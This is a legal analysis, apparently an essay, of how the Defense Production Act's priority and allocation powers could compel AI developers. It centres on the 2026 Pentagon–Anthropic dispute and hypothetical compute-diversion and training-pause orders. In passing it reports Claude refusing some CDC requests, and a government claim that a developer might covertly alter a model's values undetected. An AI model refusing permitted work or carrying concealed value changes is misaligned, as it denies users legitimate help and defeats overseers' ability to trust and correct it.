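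The exception for a firm's own use could protect a developer that trains models in its own data center and rents none of it out. A cloud provider could not use the exception because it sells computing time. A developer that had rented out 5% of its capacity over the past two years would have to accept rated orders for at least that share. However, the exception covers an "item", and computing time may not be one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024) removed the definition of that word. If computing time is a service instead, a developer that has never rented it out could argue that it does not perform that service.

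A developer might also argue that its usage restrictions are regular terms of sale, an issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

### A hypothetical order for 40,000 chips

Suppose attackers are using AI to find flaws in the software that controls the power grid, and the Department of Homeland Security wants to run its own AI system to find and fix those flaws first. A cloud provider has 100,000 chips and has committed 90,000 of them: 50,000 to an AI developer for a training run, 25,000 to other businesses, and 15,000 to a military contractor under an earlier DO order. Homeland Security places a DO order with the provider for 40,000 chips for 30 days, starting on a stated date.

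The provider cannot refuse just because it is nearly full. It would use its 10,000 idle chips first, since the regulation requires it to change its schedule only when it cannot otherwise meet the date. It would leave the military contractor alone, because that order has the same rating and came earlier. The remaining 30,000 chips would have to come from the developer and the other businesses, even though their work is already under way. The regulation has no formula for dividing the loss among unrated customers. If the provider cut them all by the same proportion, the chips would move as follows:

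| User | Chips before | Chips during the order |
|---|---|---|
| Military contractor (earlier DO order) | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| AI developer's training run | 50,000 | 30,000 |
| Other businesses | 25,000 | 15,000 |
| Idle | 10,000 | 0 |
| Homeland Security (new DO order) | 0 | 40,000 |

If the provider charges comparable customers $3 an hour for each chip, the government pays:

40,000 chips × 720 hours × $3 = $86.4 million.

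At the same rate, the displaced customers would have paid $64.8 million for their 30,000 chips. The provider therefore earns $21.6 million more from the government's order, because the order also uses chips that had been idle. The provider cannot charge extra for the disruption, and it must give the government any large-order discount it gives comparable customers.

Suppose the developer had planned a 60-day training run and was 20 days into it. Losing 20,000 chips for 30 days costs it 600,000 chip-days of work. Once it has all 50,000 chips back, it needs another

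600,000 ÷ 50,000 = 12 days

to catch up. If the provider had taken all 30,000 chips from the developer, the delay would have been 18 days. The real delay could be longer, because engineers set up a large run for a particular number of chips. The developer would have to stop, rearrange the work and restart from its last saved copy of the model. If the run would not work well on a smaller cluster, the developer might suspend it for the whole month, but it would keep the progress it had saved.

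The developer could also look for chips elsewhere. If another provider had 20,000 available at $4 an hour each, replacing the lost capacity for 30 days would cost an extra $14.4 million. In an emergency that raised demand for computing power, the developer might not find that many chips at any price.

A DX rating would make no difference here, because the provider has enough unrated capacity to fill the order. It would matter if Homeland Security wanted 90,000 chips, because a DO order could obtain at most 85,000, while a DX order could also displace the military contractor.

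### Priority access to a model

Most business customers use a model through its application programming interface, which lets their software send requests and receive answers. Rozenshtein writes that a priority order for this service would give the government "the same product everyone else gets, just first".

Suppose a developer's computers can handle a million requests a minute and that customers send 950,000 at the busiest time of day. The government places a rated order for capacity to handle 200,000. The developer has room for only 50,000 more, so it must delay or turn away 150,000 customer requests a minute, about 16% of what customers send. It could limit free users first to spare its paying customers. At night, when demand is lower, the order might not displace any customers. The government would pay the usual price for comparable access.

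The developer could avoid turning customers away by moving chips from its own research to the service. It is less clear whether a rated order could require this. Section 101(a) puts rated orders ahead of "any other contract or order", and a developer's own training run is neither. The government could answer that the regulation requires a firm to schedule its operations to meet rated delivery dates. The government has the better argument when the developer regularly moves the same chips between research and customers, but a weaker one when a cluster is used only for research. The issue would arise only if turning away other customers did not free enough capacity to fill the order.

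### Who bears the loss

A cloud provider that cuts off a customer to fill a rated order may break its contract with that customer. Section 707 of the Act (50 U.S.C. 4557) protects against damages for anything "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order. Baker reads this as covering a firm that puts a rated order ahead of an existing commercial contract.

The leading case on this protection is *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1976. During the Vietnam War, McDonnell Douglas delivered about 90 jets late to Eastern and blamed the priority given to military production. A jury awarded Eastern about $24.5 million. The appeals court overturned the award and ordered a new trial, partly because the trial judge had not let McDonnell Douglas rely on the government's informal requests for priority. The sales contracts also excused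 delays caused by government priorities, so McDonnell Douglas did not depend on the Act alone.

The decision would help a cloud provider that moved chips after an urgent call from Homeland Security, before the formal order arrived. But the provider would still have to show that the government's demand caused the breach. In the hypothetical case, it needed to take 30,000 chips from its unrated customers. If it took 35,000 and sold the extra 5,000 to someone else at a higher price, section 707 should not protect it for taking those 5,000.

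If the provider is protected, a displaced developer bears the loss from finishing its model late unless its contract or insurance covers it, though it would probably not have to pay for chips it could not use. It would also struggle to recover the loss from the government. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had a contract to buy steel from a mill whose whole output the government requisitioned during the First World War. The Supreme Court denied the company compensation because the government had taken the steel, not the contract.

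The provider has less protection if someone is injured. Suppose it took chips from a hospital's diagnostic system and a patient was harmed as a result. On Baker's reading, section 707 would not block the patient's claim, because courts would expect Congress to be explicit before displacing state tort law.

A company that has to pay such a claim cannot assume the government will reimburse it. In the 1960s, the government used the Act to make chemical companies produce Agent Orange, a herbicide that the military sprayed in Vietnam. Veterans later sued over illnesses they blamed on it, and the companies settled. Hercules, one of the manufacturers, asked the government to repay its share of the settlement, nearly $19 million, plus its legal costs. The Supreme Court ruled against the company in *Hercules v. United States* (1996), holding that section 707 gives a company a defense against liability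 but does not promise reimbursement. The Court also found no such promise implied in the contracts.

A provider could instead ask for an express promise of indemnity, which a 1958 law lets some agencies give contractors for unusually hazardous risks. But the provider probably could not make this a condition of accepting a rated order unless it asked comparable private customers for similar protection.

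### Whether an order could slow a rival's training run

The priority power is legally secure when the government orders a service that a company already sells, on the company's usual terms, since even supporters of the narrow reading accept that use. A cloud provider could still challenge an order that lacks a date or is for an unapproved program, but the government could correct the mistake and send the order again.

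The hypothetical order delayed a training run by 12 days as a side effect. Using a priority order to slow a particular run on purpose would be much harder. The provider decides which unrated customers lose their chips, and it might protect a large developer whose business it wants to keep. To be sure of displacing the run completely, the government would have to order all 85,000 chips not already under a rated order, which would cost $183.6 million for 30 days. The developer could then move to another provider, and if it trained on its own chips, the government might not be able to order them at all.

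The regulation also prohibits ordering more than the buyer needs or requiring delivery too early. The order for 85,000 chips would be unlawful if officials wanted them only to keep them from a developer. A company that hoped to use a rating against a competitor would face the same limits, and agencies may refuse to help anyone trying to "gain competitive advantage".

Priority orders in a real emergency could still slow a rival developer considerably. If defending hospitals and the power grid required hundreds of thousands of chips, rated orders to several cloud providers could delay many commercial training runs at once, giving developers with their own data centers an advantage over those that rent. But a priority order always requires the supplier to deliver something to a buyer, so a government that wanted the chips to sit idle would need the allocation power instead.

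## Removing usage limits or retraining a model: the Pentagon's demand on Anthropic

A priority order helps a customer who would otherwise have to wait. In early 2026 the Pentagon already had Anthropic's Claude models running on its systems, but wanted to use them in ways its contracts did not allow. The resulting dispute is the closest the government is known to have come to using Title I against an AI developer.

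### The ultimatum and its outcome

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a group of models for national security customers, through other contractors' platforms. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon's usage terms were already looser than those for businesses. The Pentagon could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

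In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give the Defense Department's three million personnel access to commercial models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made this a general policy in an AI strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. He gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also told them to avoid models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. The memorandum therefore covered both contract terms and training, but as procurement matters, and it did not mention the Defense Production Act.

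Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), explained why in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. Agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and he feared AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He thought current models were too unreliable to run fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defense. He said Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon improve their reliability, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

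At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but he said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. The Pentagon's Emil Michael later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had expected the military to call the company in real time if it needed an exception. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) denied wanting any role in operational decisions.

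The Pentagon's position also has support outside the government. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a think tank aligned with Trump, argues that a supplier of mission-critical AI creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* (Lee, Loring and Ryan, 2026), a law firm's analysis, takes both sides seriously. It describes the Pentagon's case as an argument that in a democracy the military answers to Congress, the courts and the chain of command, not to software vendors.

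Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, 27 February, to agree. If it did not, he warned, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, or he might use the Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

At 3:47 p.m. on the Friday, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies up to six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) write in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* that the administration had "apparently dropped" its threat to use the Act. The administration issued no order under the Act, so no court has ruled on whether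 it could have.

On 27 August 2026 the district court set the designation aside, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) to uphold a parallel exclusion under a different law. Anthropic's request for the full court to rehear that case was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would grant it.

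The phase-out could have led to a different order under the Act, one requiring Anthropic to keep supplying Claude on the existing terms. Hegseth declared that Anthropic "will continue to provide" its services for up to six months, and Trump threatened to use the "Full Power of the Presidency" if the company did not help. That order would have been much easier to defend than the one Hegseth had threatened, because it would have covered a service Anthropic already sold. The government did not need it, since Amodei offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost during the transition.

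### The same model without usage restrictions

The order Hegseth threatened would probably have required Anthropic only to give its permission, without doing any engineering. The district court found that the Pentagon's usage policy was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not see what military users asked Claude, and it could not alter a model or shut it down once the Pentagon had deployed it.

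The government could have tried to compel that permission in two ways. It could have written a new contract for Claude allowing "any lawful use", attached a priority rating, and required Anthropic to accept. The argument would be that a model with the same weights and abilities is the same product, sold on different terms. Or the president, who can allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary, could have allocated Claude to the military on the condition that Anthropic not restrict lawful uses.

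Anthropic's own conduct helps the government's case. The company already varied its terms from customer to customer, and it was willing to remove most of the remaining restrictions on the Pentagon. If Claude stayed the same product through those changes, it is hard to see why removing two more restrictions would make it a new one.

Anthropic would answer that its restrictions are part of the service, and that it has never offered Claude to anyone at the Pentagon without these two. During the negotiations it said that giving up its essential limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". It could also argue that a limit based on reliability describes what the product can do, just as an order to certify a ten-ton crane for twenty tons would not make it stronger. This argument suits autonomous weapons better than surveillance. Amodei did warn the Pentagon that Claude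 might collect more information about Americans than a user intended, but he would object to mass surveillance even if Claude did it flawlessly.

The Commerce Department's rules help Anthropic somewhat, since they let a firm refuse a rated order from a buyer who will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale". The two restrictions had been in the Pentagon's usage policy from the start, so they probably qualify. The Act bans giving rated orders worse terms than comparable customers get, but this would not help the government, because the Pentagon's terms were already better than those businesses got. Commerce could still override the refusal.

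The facts that came out in court make the government's case look weaker than it did to Rozenshtein, who leaned slightly toward the government the day after Hegseth met with Amodei. The Pentagon already had Claude, and no other customer's order was in its way. With no orders to prioritize and no obvious shortage to allocate, the order would only have changed the terms. On the narrow reading, the power to make a firm accept a contract exists to secure priority, which this order would not have done. On the broad reading, the president may attach conditions to an allocation, but there must still be an allocation to attach them to.

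If the military suddenly needed ten times as much access to Claude in an emergency, the president would have a real reason to allocate the service, and he could set the terms of use in the same order. A developer would then find it harder to separate those terms from the allocation.

### A retrained model

Even if Anthropic had waived its contractual usage limits, Claude might not have done everything the Pentagon wanted. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written "constitution" of principles such as avoiding harm and respecting privacy. According to the D.C. Circuit, restrictions that Anthropic encodes in Claude have stopped it from performing tasks for government users more than once. The district court describes a 2025 incident in which the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve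 it. If a model still refused military tasks after its developer had waived the contract terms, the government might demand that the developer retrain it.

The government's best argument for ordering Anthropic to retrain Claude is that retraining is a "service" under the Act. If the president designated advanced AI as a critical technology, a government lawyer could argue that Claude is a "critical technology item" and that retraining it is part of its development. The president could then require Anthropic to accept a paid contract to retrain the model.

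This argument has two gaps. First, a critical technology item has to be a "material", which a model may not be, and retraining a model is only indirectly an effort to develop or use the servers that run it. Second, even if retraining is a service, the definition does not establish that a firm must perform a service it has chosen not to offer.

Anthropic would also argue that the retrained model would be a new product. Lee and colleagues write that removing trained safeguards "produces a fundamentally different system", because the safeguards shape how the model reasons as well as which requests it refuses. They think the altered model would behave unpredictably in settings such as targeting. The court record also supports Anthropic's argument, because it shows that the company cannot update Claude like ordinary software and must train a new model to replace the old one. The Pentagon and its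 cloud providers then test the replacement before using it.

That evidence is weaker than it seems, because if every newly trained model is a new product, so is every routine upgrade, and Anthropic supplies those willingly. Claude Gov is a bigger problem for the company. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to provide "custom models for national security customers", and Lee and colleagues describe Claude Gov as a version fine-tuned to have fewer restrictions. Anthropic would struggle to argue that it does not adapt models for the military, and would have to make the narrower claim that it does not adapt them for these two purposes.

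A court could reasonably accept or reject that claim. The engineers would be doing the same kind of work for the Pentagon as they had done before, but the company would be forced to build something it had refused to build for anyone. Judging the work by its purpose fits the Act's history better, because the carmakers and mask makers of 2020 did not object to what the government wanted to do with their products.

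The wording of the contract would also matter, because the president must find that a firm is "capable" of performing it. If the contract called for a model reliable enough to control weapons on its own, Anthropic could argue that nobody can yet build one. If it called only for a model that no longer refused to do so, Anthropic could hardly deny being capable, and the Pentagon would receive a model that its maker considered unsafe for the job.

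### The comparison with Apple

The FBI's dispute with Apple in 2015 and 2016 is the closest precedent for making a technology company override its own product's design. In the best-known case, the FBI wanted to search the iPhone of one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. A magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would disable the phone's defenses against repeated guesses at the passcode. Apple objected, and the FBI dropped the case in March 2016 after someone else helped it unlock the phone. Another magistrate judge, in New York, refused a similar request about a drug suspect's iPhone.

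In both cases the government relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate in aid of" their jurisdiction. The Act does not mention companies, products or technical help, so the government had to argue that a court's power to approve a search included the power to make the phone's manufacturer assist. Under a 1977 Supreme Court decision about a telephone company, judges consider how closely the company is connected to the investigation, how heavy the burden would be, and whether the government needs the help.

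The Defense Production Act expressly lets the president make firms accept and perform contracts, so it gives the government a much stronger basis than the All Writs Act did against Apple. The president decides whether the work would promote the national defense and whether the firm can do it, whereas under the All Writs Act a judge weighs the need and the burden. Apple could argue that the government had no power to conscript it at all, but Anthropic would have to argue that the government's acknowledged power to compel work does not cover this kind of work.

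The effects of the Pentagon's demand would also be easier to contain. Apple warned that software written for one phone could endanger the security of millions of others, whereas a retrained Claude could be limited to government systems while other customers kept the original. As Rozenshtein suggests, though, the New York judge's reluctance could carry over to an order to retrain Claude.

### Whether training is speech

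Apple also argued that the First Amendment protected it from having to write code it disagreed with, but the FBI withdrew before a court could decide. Anthropic could make a more direct version of this argument. According to Rozenshtein, if decisions about training are editorial choices, an order to remove Claude's safeguards would make the company express values it rejects. Amodei has said training gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". The D.C. Circuit quoted those words when it described how Anthropic restricts its model, but the company could cite them as evidence that it trains Claude to express something.

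The most relevant Supreme Court decision is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), on Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could remove or demote posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But a majority explained that selecting and arranging other people's posts according to a platform's own standards is expression, much like a newspaper editor's work. A developer could argue that it does something similar when it writes principles and trains a model to answer according to them.

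In Moody v. NetChoice, the Supreme Court's majority left open whether the First Amendment protects a feed that responds only to users' behavior. Justice Barrett, who joined the majority, questioned whether a company makes an expressive choice if it lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful. Justice Alito, in an opinion joined by Justices Thomas and Gorsuch, asked whether decisions by algorithms that even their creators do not fully understand are as expressive as human ones. Anthropic could reply that people wrote Claude's constitution, but the government could respond that nobody at the company chooses how Claude applies it.

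On the opposing view, an order to retrain a model regulates how a product works, not what the company says. A model that sorts location records or identifies a target has no audience, and nobody would take its output as Anthropic's opinion. The government could cite *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), in which the Supreme Court allowed Congress to withhold funds from universities whose law schools did not give military recruiters equal access. The Court reasoned that hosting recruiters did not make a school endorse the military's policies, which it remained free to criticize. Anthropic would prefer *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Court held that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites whose message she opposed. Retraining is also custom work, but a wedding website is meant to convey a message. The speech argument is therefore stronger for a model that converses with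 people than for one that controls a weapon.

Even if a court treated training as speech, the government could win by showing that its order was a narrow way to serve a compelling interest. National defense is a compelling interest, but Hegseth told Anthropic that he had "many other vendors to choose from", which makes it hard to argue that he needed to override the company's objections. The government would have a much better case in an emergency if only one developer had a suitable model.

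The First Amendment protects usage restrictions less than training, because a company that waives a contract term under orders expresses very little. The D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's First Amendment challenge to its exclusion because the Pentagon had acted on the company's refusal to accept a contract term rather than its support for AI regulation. The government could use this distinction to defend an order about contract terms, although forcing a company to sell is a greater intrusion than declining to buy. Anthropic won its First Amendment claim in the district court because the judge found that the government had retaliated against it for public criticism. She did not rule on its other speech theories, and her decision did not depend on whether training a model is speech.

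### Both a risk and indispensable

Amodei called Hegseth's two threats "inherently contradictory", because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. The district court judge used this contradiction against the government, reasoning that Hegseth would not have proposed compelling Anthropic to supply its models if officials had really believed the company might sabotage them.

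The two positions are easier to reconcile than this suggests, because the more an army depends on a supplier, the more harm the supplier can do by holding back. Endrias and Rozenshtein thought the designation unlawful, but they accept that a vendor that can restrict uses during an operation creates a single point of failure. Section 101(a) also does not require the president to find that a company is indispensable. The word "essential" matters only if the government relies on the definition of critical technology, where it describes the technology rather than the company.

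The positions conflict as remedies, because one would keep Claude in military systems and the other would remove it. Anything the government says in support of one becomes evidence against the other. When Trump announced the ban, he wrote of Claude, "We don't need it, we don't want it", which would have made it hard for a government lawyer to defend an order to supply Claude the following week. OpenAI's classified contract with the Pentagon, announced within a day of the ban, would also have been awkward for the government, because OpenAI claimed to have kept similar limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Endrias and Rozenshtein note that OpenAI's published terms may amount to little more than "all lawful use". If OpenAI's limits are real, however, the Pentagon would struggle to argue that it needed to remove Anthropic's.

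These statements would probably not prevent a later order in a real emergency. The government's needs changed quickly even in 2026. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The district court cites news reports that by April the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos, a newer model that Anthropic was offering for cyber defense. A president who needed such a model during an attack could explain why the earlier ban no longer reflected the country's interests.

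Distrust is a more lasting obstacle to forced retraining. The government argued in district court that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model to reflect its own moral and policy judgments, and that outsiders would struggle to detect the change. An order to retrain Claude would have relied on Anthropic to make the changes. If officials believed the government's argument, they would have had good reason to look for another supplier, or to seek the weights and retrain the model themselves.

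## Allocation orders that divert computing power or impose a pause

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model in ways the company did not allow. In another emergency, the government might want to restrict a developer's work, for example by stopping a training run or keeping a finished model off the market because it is too good at breaking into computer systems. A priority order can only make a supplier deliver something, so officials would have to use the allocation power in the second half of section 101(a).

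### Set-asides, allotments and directives

Under the eCFR's *Allocation Actions* (15 CFR 700.30 to 700.36), the Commerce Department can issue three kinds of allocation order:

- A set-aside makes a company reserve materials, services or capacity for rated orders it has not yet received. A cloud provider might have to keep 20,000 chips free for the military.
- An allotment fixes the maximum quantity of a material, service or facility that may go to a specific defense use, as officials did with steel in the Korean War.
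- A directive makes a company take certain actions or refrain from them.

Commerce's examples of a directive come close to describing a pause. A directive can require a company to "stop or reduce production of an item". It can also ban the use of particular materials or facilities, or require a company to switch them "from one purpose to another". Unlike the rules for rated orders, the allocation rules list no grounds for refusal. A company that cannot fully comply with an allocation order must tell Commerce immediately and do as much as it can.

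The same rules let Commerce issue these orders only as a last resort, when priority orders cannot secure enough of something for national defense, or could do so only by severely disrupting the civilian economy for a long time. Commerce may not ration goods or services "at the retail level". It must spread the burden fairly among suppliers, and no company should have to give up "a disproportionate share of the civilian market".

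Before issuing an allocation order, Commerce must write a plan that covers the emergency, the objective, the companies affected, the quantities involved and the likely effect on civilian customers. The rules set no minimum time for writing the plan, so officials could finish it in a day. Each order also needs specific start and end dates, so Commerce could not tell a developer to stop training until further notice. It could, however, issue a second order when the first expired.

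A president could avoid some of these limits by having FEMA issue the order, because FEMA exempted itself from the last-resort and fairness policies for disasters that have happened or are imminent. The president could also sign an order personally, because section 101(d) requires rules only from agencies that hold delegated power. Either order would still have to comply with the statute.

### The findings on scarcity and hardship

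For an order that controls the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, section 101(b) also requires the president to find two things. The first is that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense. The second is that meeting defense needs without the order would disrupt the market enough to cause "appreciable hardship".

The history in the U.S. Code is further evidence against the Congressional Research Service's view that any use of Title I requires these findings. The 1953 amendment restricted the Title I powers only in the civilian market and kept them for defense production, so an order about one company's defense work does not require the findings.

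It is harder to say when orders about AI would control general distribution. One developer's cluster is only part of the market, but a few companies own most of the advanced chips, so orders to several of them could determine what computing power everyone else can rent.

It is also unclear whether the condition covers services. Congress added "services" to the allocation clause in 1991 but left "material" unchanged in section 101(b), so an order for rented computing time or access to a model might not require findings. A developer could argue that the Act's definition of materials includes "services ancillary to the use of" materials, which could describe time on a chip. Executive orders already apply the procedure to services, so a careful president would make the findings anyway.

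The president would not find it difficult to make the two findings required to control a civilian market. Trump's 2020 finding on meat and Biden's 2022 finding on infant formula ingredients each took one sentence. In July 2026, the White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 101 of the Defense Production Act* (2026) made both findings for scrap that contains critical minerals, largely in the statute's words. It also let the commerce secretary add other minerals to the category. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would limit control of a civilian market to one year, with an extension of up to 180 days.

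Commerce used the July finding within a week. Its directive requires American sellers of tungsten scrap and "black mass" (shredded lithium-ion battery scrap) to sell those materials only to US persons for a year from 27 August 2026. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes it as Commerce's first allocation order restricting exports. Companies can apply for exceptions, and Commerce intends to answer within 14 days.

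An equivalent order for AI might require cloud providers to sell all their time on advanced chips to American customers. If the president found the chips scarce and critical, the scrap directive would be a close precedent. It would be a poor precedent for a pause, because Commerce restricted sales abroad to increase the domestic supply. Bergeson, Engler and Schmit (2026), in *Commerce Publishes Temporary Final Rule Restricting Export of "Black Mass"*, quote the department's aim as "to immediately secure the supply" of these minerals. A company can get an exception by showing that compliance would reduce the supply.

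### Diverting a cluster to repair work

Suppose a developer has finished a model that can find unknown flaws in the software that runs water plants and hospitals, and can write code to exploit them. The developer is already training a stronger successor on 100,000 chips in its own data center, which it has never rented to anyone. The Department of Homeland Security wants 80,000 of those chips for 30 days, so that the finished model can find the flaws and engineers can fix them before attackers exploit them.

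The order's purpose is easy to defend, because the Act's definition of national defense includes "critical infrastructure protection and restoration". Moving the data center from training to repair work matches Commerce's example of diverting a facility "from one purpose to another". The order would affect one company's cluster, so it would probably not need the section 101(b) findings.

Commerce could also show that a priority order might fail, because this developer has never sold computing time and its own training run is not a competing order. The allocation clause avoids both problems because it covers facilities whether or not their owners sell access to them.

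The fairness policy is more of an obstacle. Suppose four developers own 100,000, 150,000, 250,000 and 300,000 chips, or 800,000 in all. Taking all 80,000 from the smallest would cost it 80% of its cluster. If Commerce spread the burden evenly, each company would give up 10%:

10,000 + 15,000 + 25,000 + 30,000 = 80,000 chips.

Commerce might still have a good reason to take all the computing power from one company. To use the other three data centers, the developer would have to copy a dangerous model's weights onto its rivals' machines, where more people could steal them. Commerce could also describe the order as allocating the work of repairing the model, which only one company can supply.

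The allocation rules do not provide for payment, so the government would probably attach a rated contract to the directive. At $3 an hour for each chip, it would pay

80,000 chips × 720 hours × $3 = $172.8 million.

The successor's training would slow to a fifth of its planned speed, or stop if the run could not continue on 20,000 chips. Officials also worried about the successor might welcome that. Such a delay is lawful as a side effect, but the plan would have to explain why the repair work needed 80,000 chips. An inflated figure would give the developer a reason to sue.

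### Stopping a training run

Suppose the repair work needs no extra chips, but officials want the developer to stop training the successor model because they expect it to be much better at attacking networks.

These allocation orders could probably satisfy the Defense Production Act's definition of national defense. Protecting critical infrastructure can reasonably include preventing the creation of a powerful new weapon, and the U.S. Code defines homeland security to include efforts "to reduce the vulnerability of the United States to terrorism". The government would be predicting the danger of an unfinished model, but tests of the current model could make that prediction quite specific. The orders would also apply to things the Act allows the government to allocate, because chips are materials and data centers are facilities.

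The dispute would be over whether a pause counts as allocation. To allocate something ordinarily means to assign it to a person or a use, and an order that leaves 100,000 chips idle assigns them to neither. Leaving them idle for thirty days would also waste $216 million of computing time at the same hourly rate, and neither section 101 nor Commerce's rules provide for the government to pay.

A government lawyer would have some good arguments that the allocation power covers a pause. During the Second World War, officials with a similar power banned nonessential production. In 1951 Congress amended section 101 to forbid limits on how much livestock a processor could slaughter, a provision it removed two years later. Congress would have had little reason to forbid these limits if it thought the president had no power to limit production. The order could also prohibit only one training run and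 let the developer use the data center for anything else, which looks more like dividing a facility among its possible uses.

These replies show that allocation can include restraint, but the restraints they rely on were meant to relieve shortages. The wartime bans on making refrigerators and cars released steel and factory space for weapons, whereas a ban on training a dangerous model would release chips that, in this example, the government does not need. Commerce's policy also permits allocation only when there is a shortage or when priority orders would disrupt civilian supply. If the president could forbid any use of a facility that he considered a threat to critical infrastructure, section 101(a) would become a general power to regulate dangerous technology, and a developer would immediately raise the major questions doctrine.

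Unlike an order to pause AI development, Trump's meatpacking order of April 2020 used the Act to keep an industry running after its operations had become dangerous. COVID-19 was spreading among workers in meat plants, and some states had ordered plants to close for safety. Trump warned in the order, which the U.S. Code reprints, that closing one large beef plant could deprive the country of over 10 million servings in a day. He told the agriculture secretary to "take all appropriate action" under section 101 to ensure that processors continued operating.

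Biden's infant formula order two years later followed a similar pattern. Abbott, the largest manufacturer, had recalled formula made at its Michigan plant after four infants fell ill. Biden used the Act to get ingredients to manufacturers so that they could relieve the shortage, not to keep suspect formula off the shelves.

The meatpacking order does help the government in one way. Trump treated the allocation power as covering how a plant runs as well as who gets its meat, and he wanted the plants to follow federal health guidance while they operated. A president could try something similar with an AI developer that does defense work, relying on the phrase "upon such conditions" to allocate its data center to that work on condition that it follow specified security and testing standards. The developer would have to pause if it could not meet the standards. Such an order would be much easier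 to defend than a bare order to stop, but the argument works only if the government wants the data center to produce something.

A president who feared the successor and had no use for the chips would therefore have a weak legal case. The president could argue that the order was lawful on its face, and a developer might obey while it sued, particularly if the threat was convincing. But to uphold the order, a court would have to read "allocate" to mean "prohibit" in a statute that presidents have used for 75 years to increase supplies.

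### Withholding a finished model

Officials might worry more about the model that already exists. Suppose the developer plans to sell access to the public next week, but the government wants it to wait 60 days while hospitals and water utilities repair their systems.

The link to infrastructure protection is more direct than in the training case because testers have already found the flaws. Classifying the model is harder. If the government calls the model a material, an order to keep it from everyone would control its general distribution, so the president would have to find that the model is scarce and that national defense has "requirements" for it. Scarcity would be hard to show because a developer can copy a model at almost no cost, and a government that wants nobody to have the model has no requirements for it.

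If the government instead calls access to the model a service, it can argue that section 101(b) does not apply. But Commerce has a policy against rationing services at the retail level, and that policy seems to cover chatbot subscriptions. Commerce could limit the order to business customers, but attackers could then easily use retail subscriptions.

Commerce would have a better case if the order directed the model to particular users. It could require the developer to reserve the service for hospitals, utilities and the companies that write their software. The service is scarce because the developer has a limited number of chips to run the model and defenders urgently need that capacity. The public would have to wait because the reserved users had priority. FEMA's 2020 order on masks and the 2026 scrap directive similarly overrode a seller's choice of customer.

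Scarcity justifies even this order only to the extent that the defenders need the capacity. If the developer could handle a million requests a minute and the defenders sent only 300,000, scarcity would not justify denying the public the other 700,000. The government would again be relying on safety alone to withhold them.

Section 707 would give a developer that obeyed the order some protection from liability to customers who had paid for early access. If the developer had planned to publish the weights instead of selling access, it could also argue that the order restrained its speech. The government would have to act before publication, because afterwards anyone could have a copy.

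### Closing the trailing labs

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a far larger use of the Act. In one of its two endings, the president uses the Act to shut down the advanced AI projects of five trailing American companies, which sell most of their computing power to the leader, a fictional company called OpenBrain. The sales raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, which lets the United States slow down and work on safety without losing its lead over China.

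Moving computing power is much closer to what the Act allows than closing a company's research program is. If OpenBrain were building a model for the military, a directive could make the other companies run OpenBrain's work in their data centers for a fixed period. Chipmakers sell to anyone who can pay, so Commerce could also use rated orders and allotments to send most of the next year's chip output to OpenBrain, much as officials once decided who got steel. That would take longer than the scenario allows, but it would be a fairly ordinary use of Title I.

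Forcing the trailing companies to sell chips they already own would take their property permanently, rather than control what they do with it for a time, as a directive does. Congress put the power to take property in a separate title of the 1950 Act and let that power lapse in 1953.

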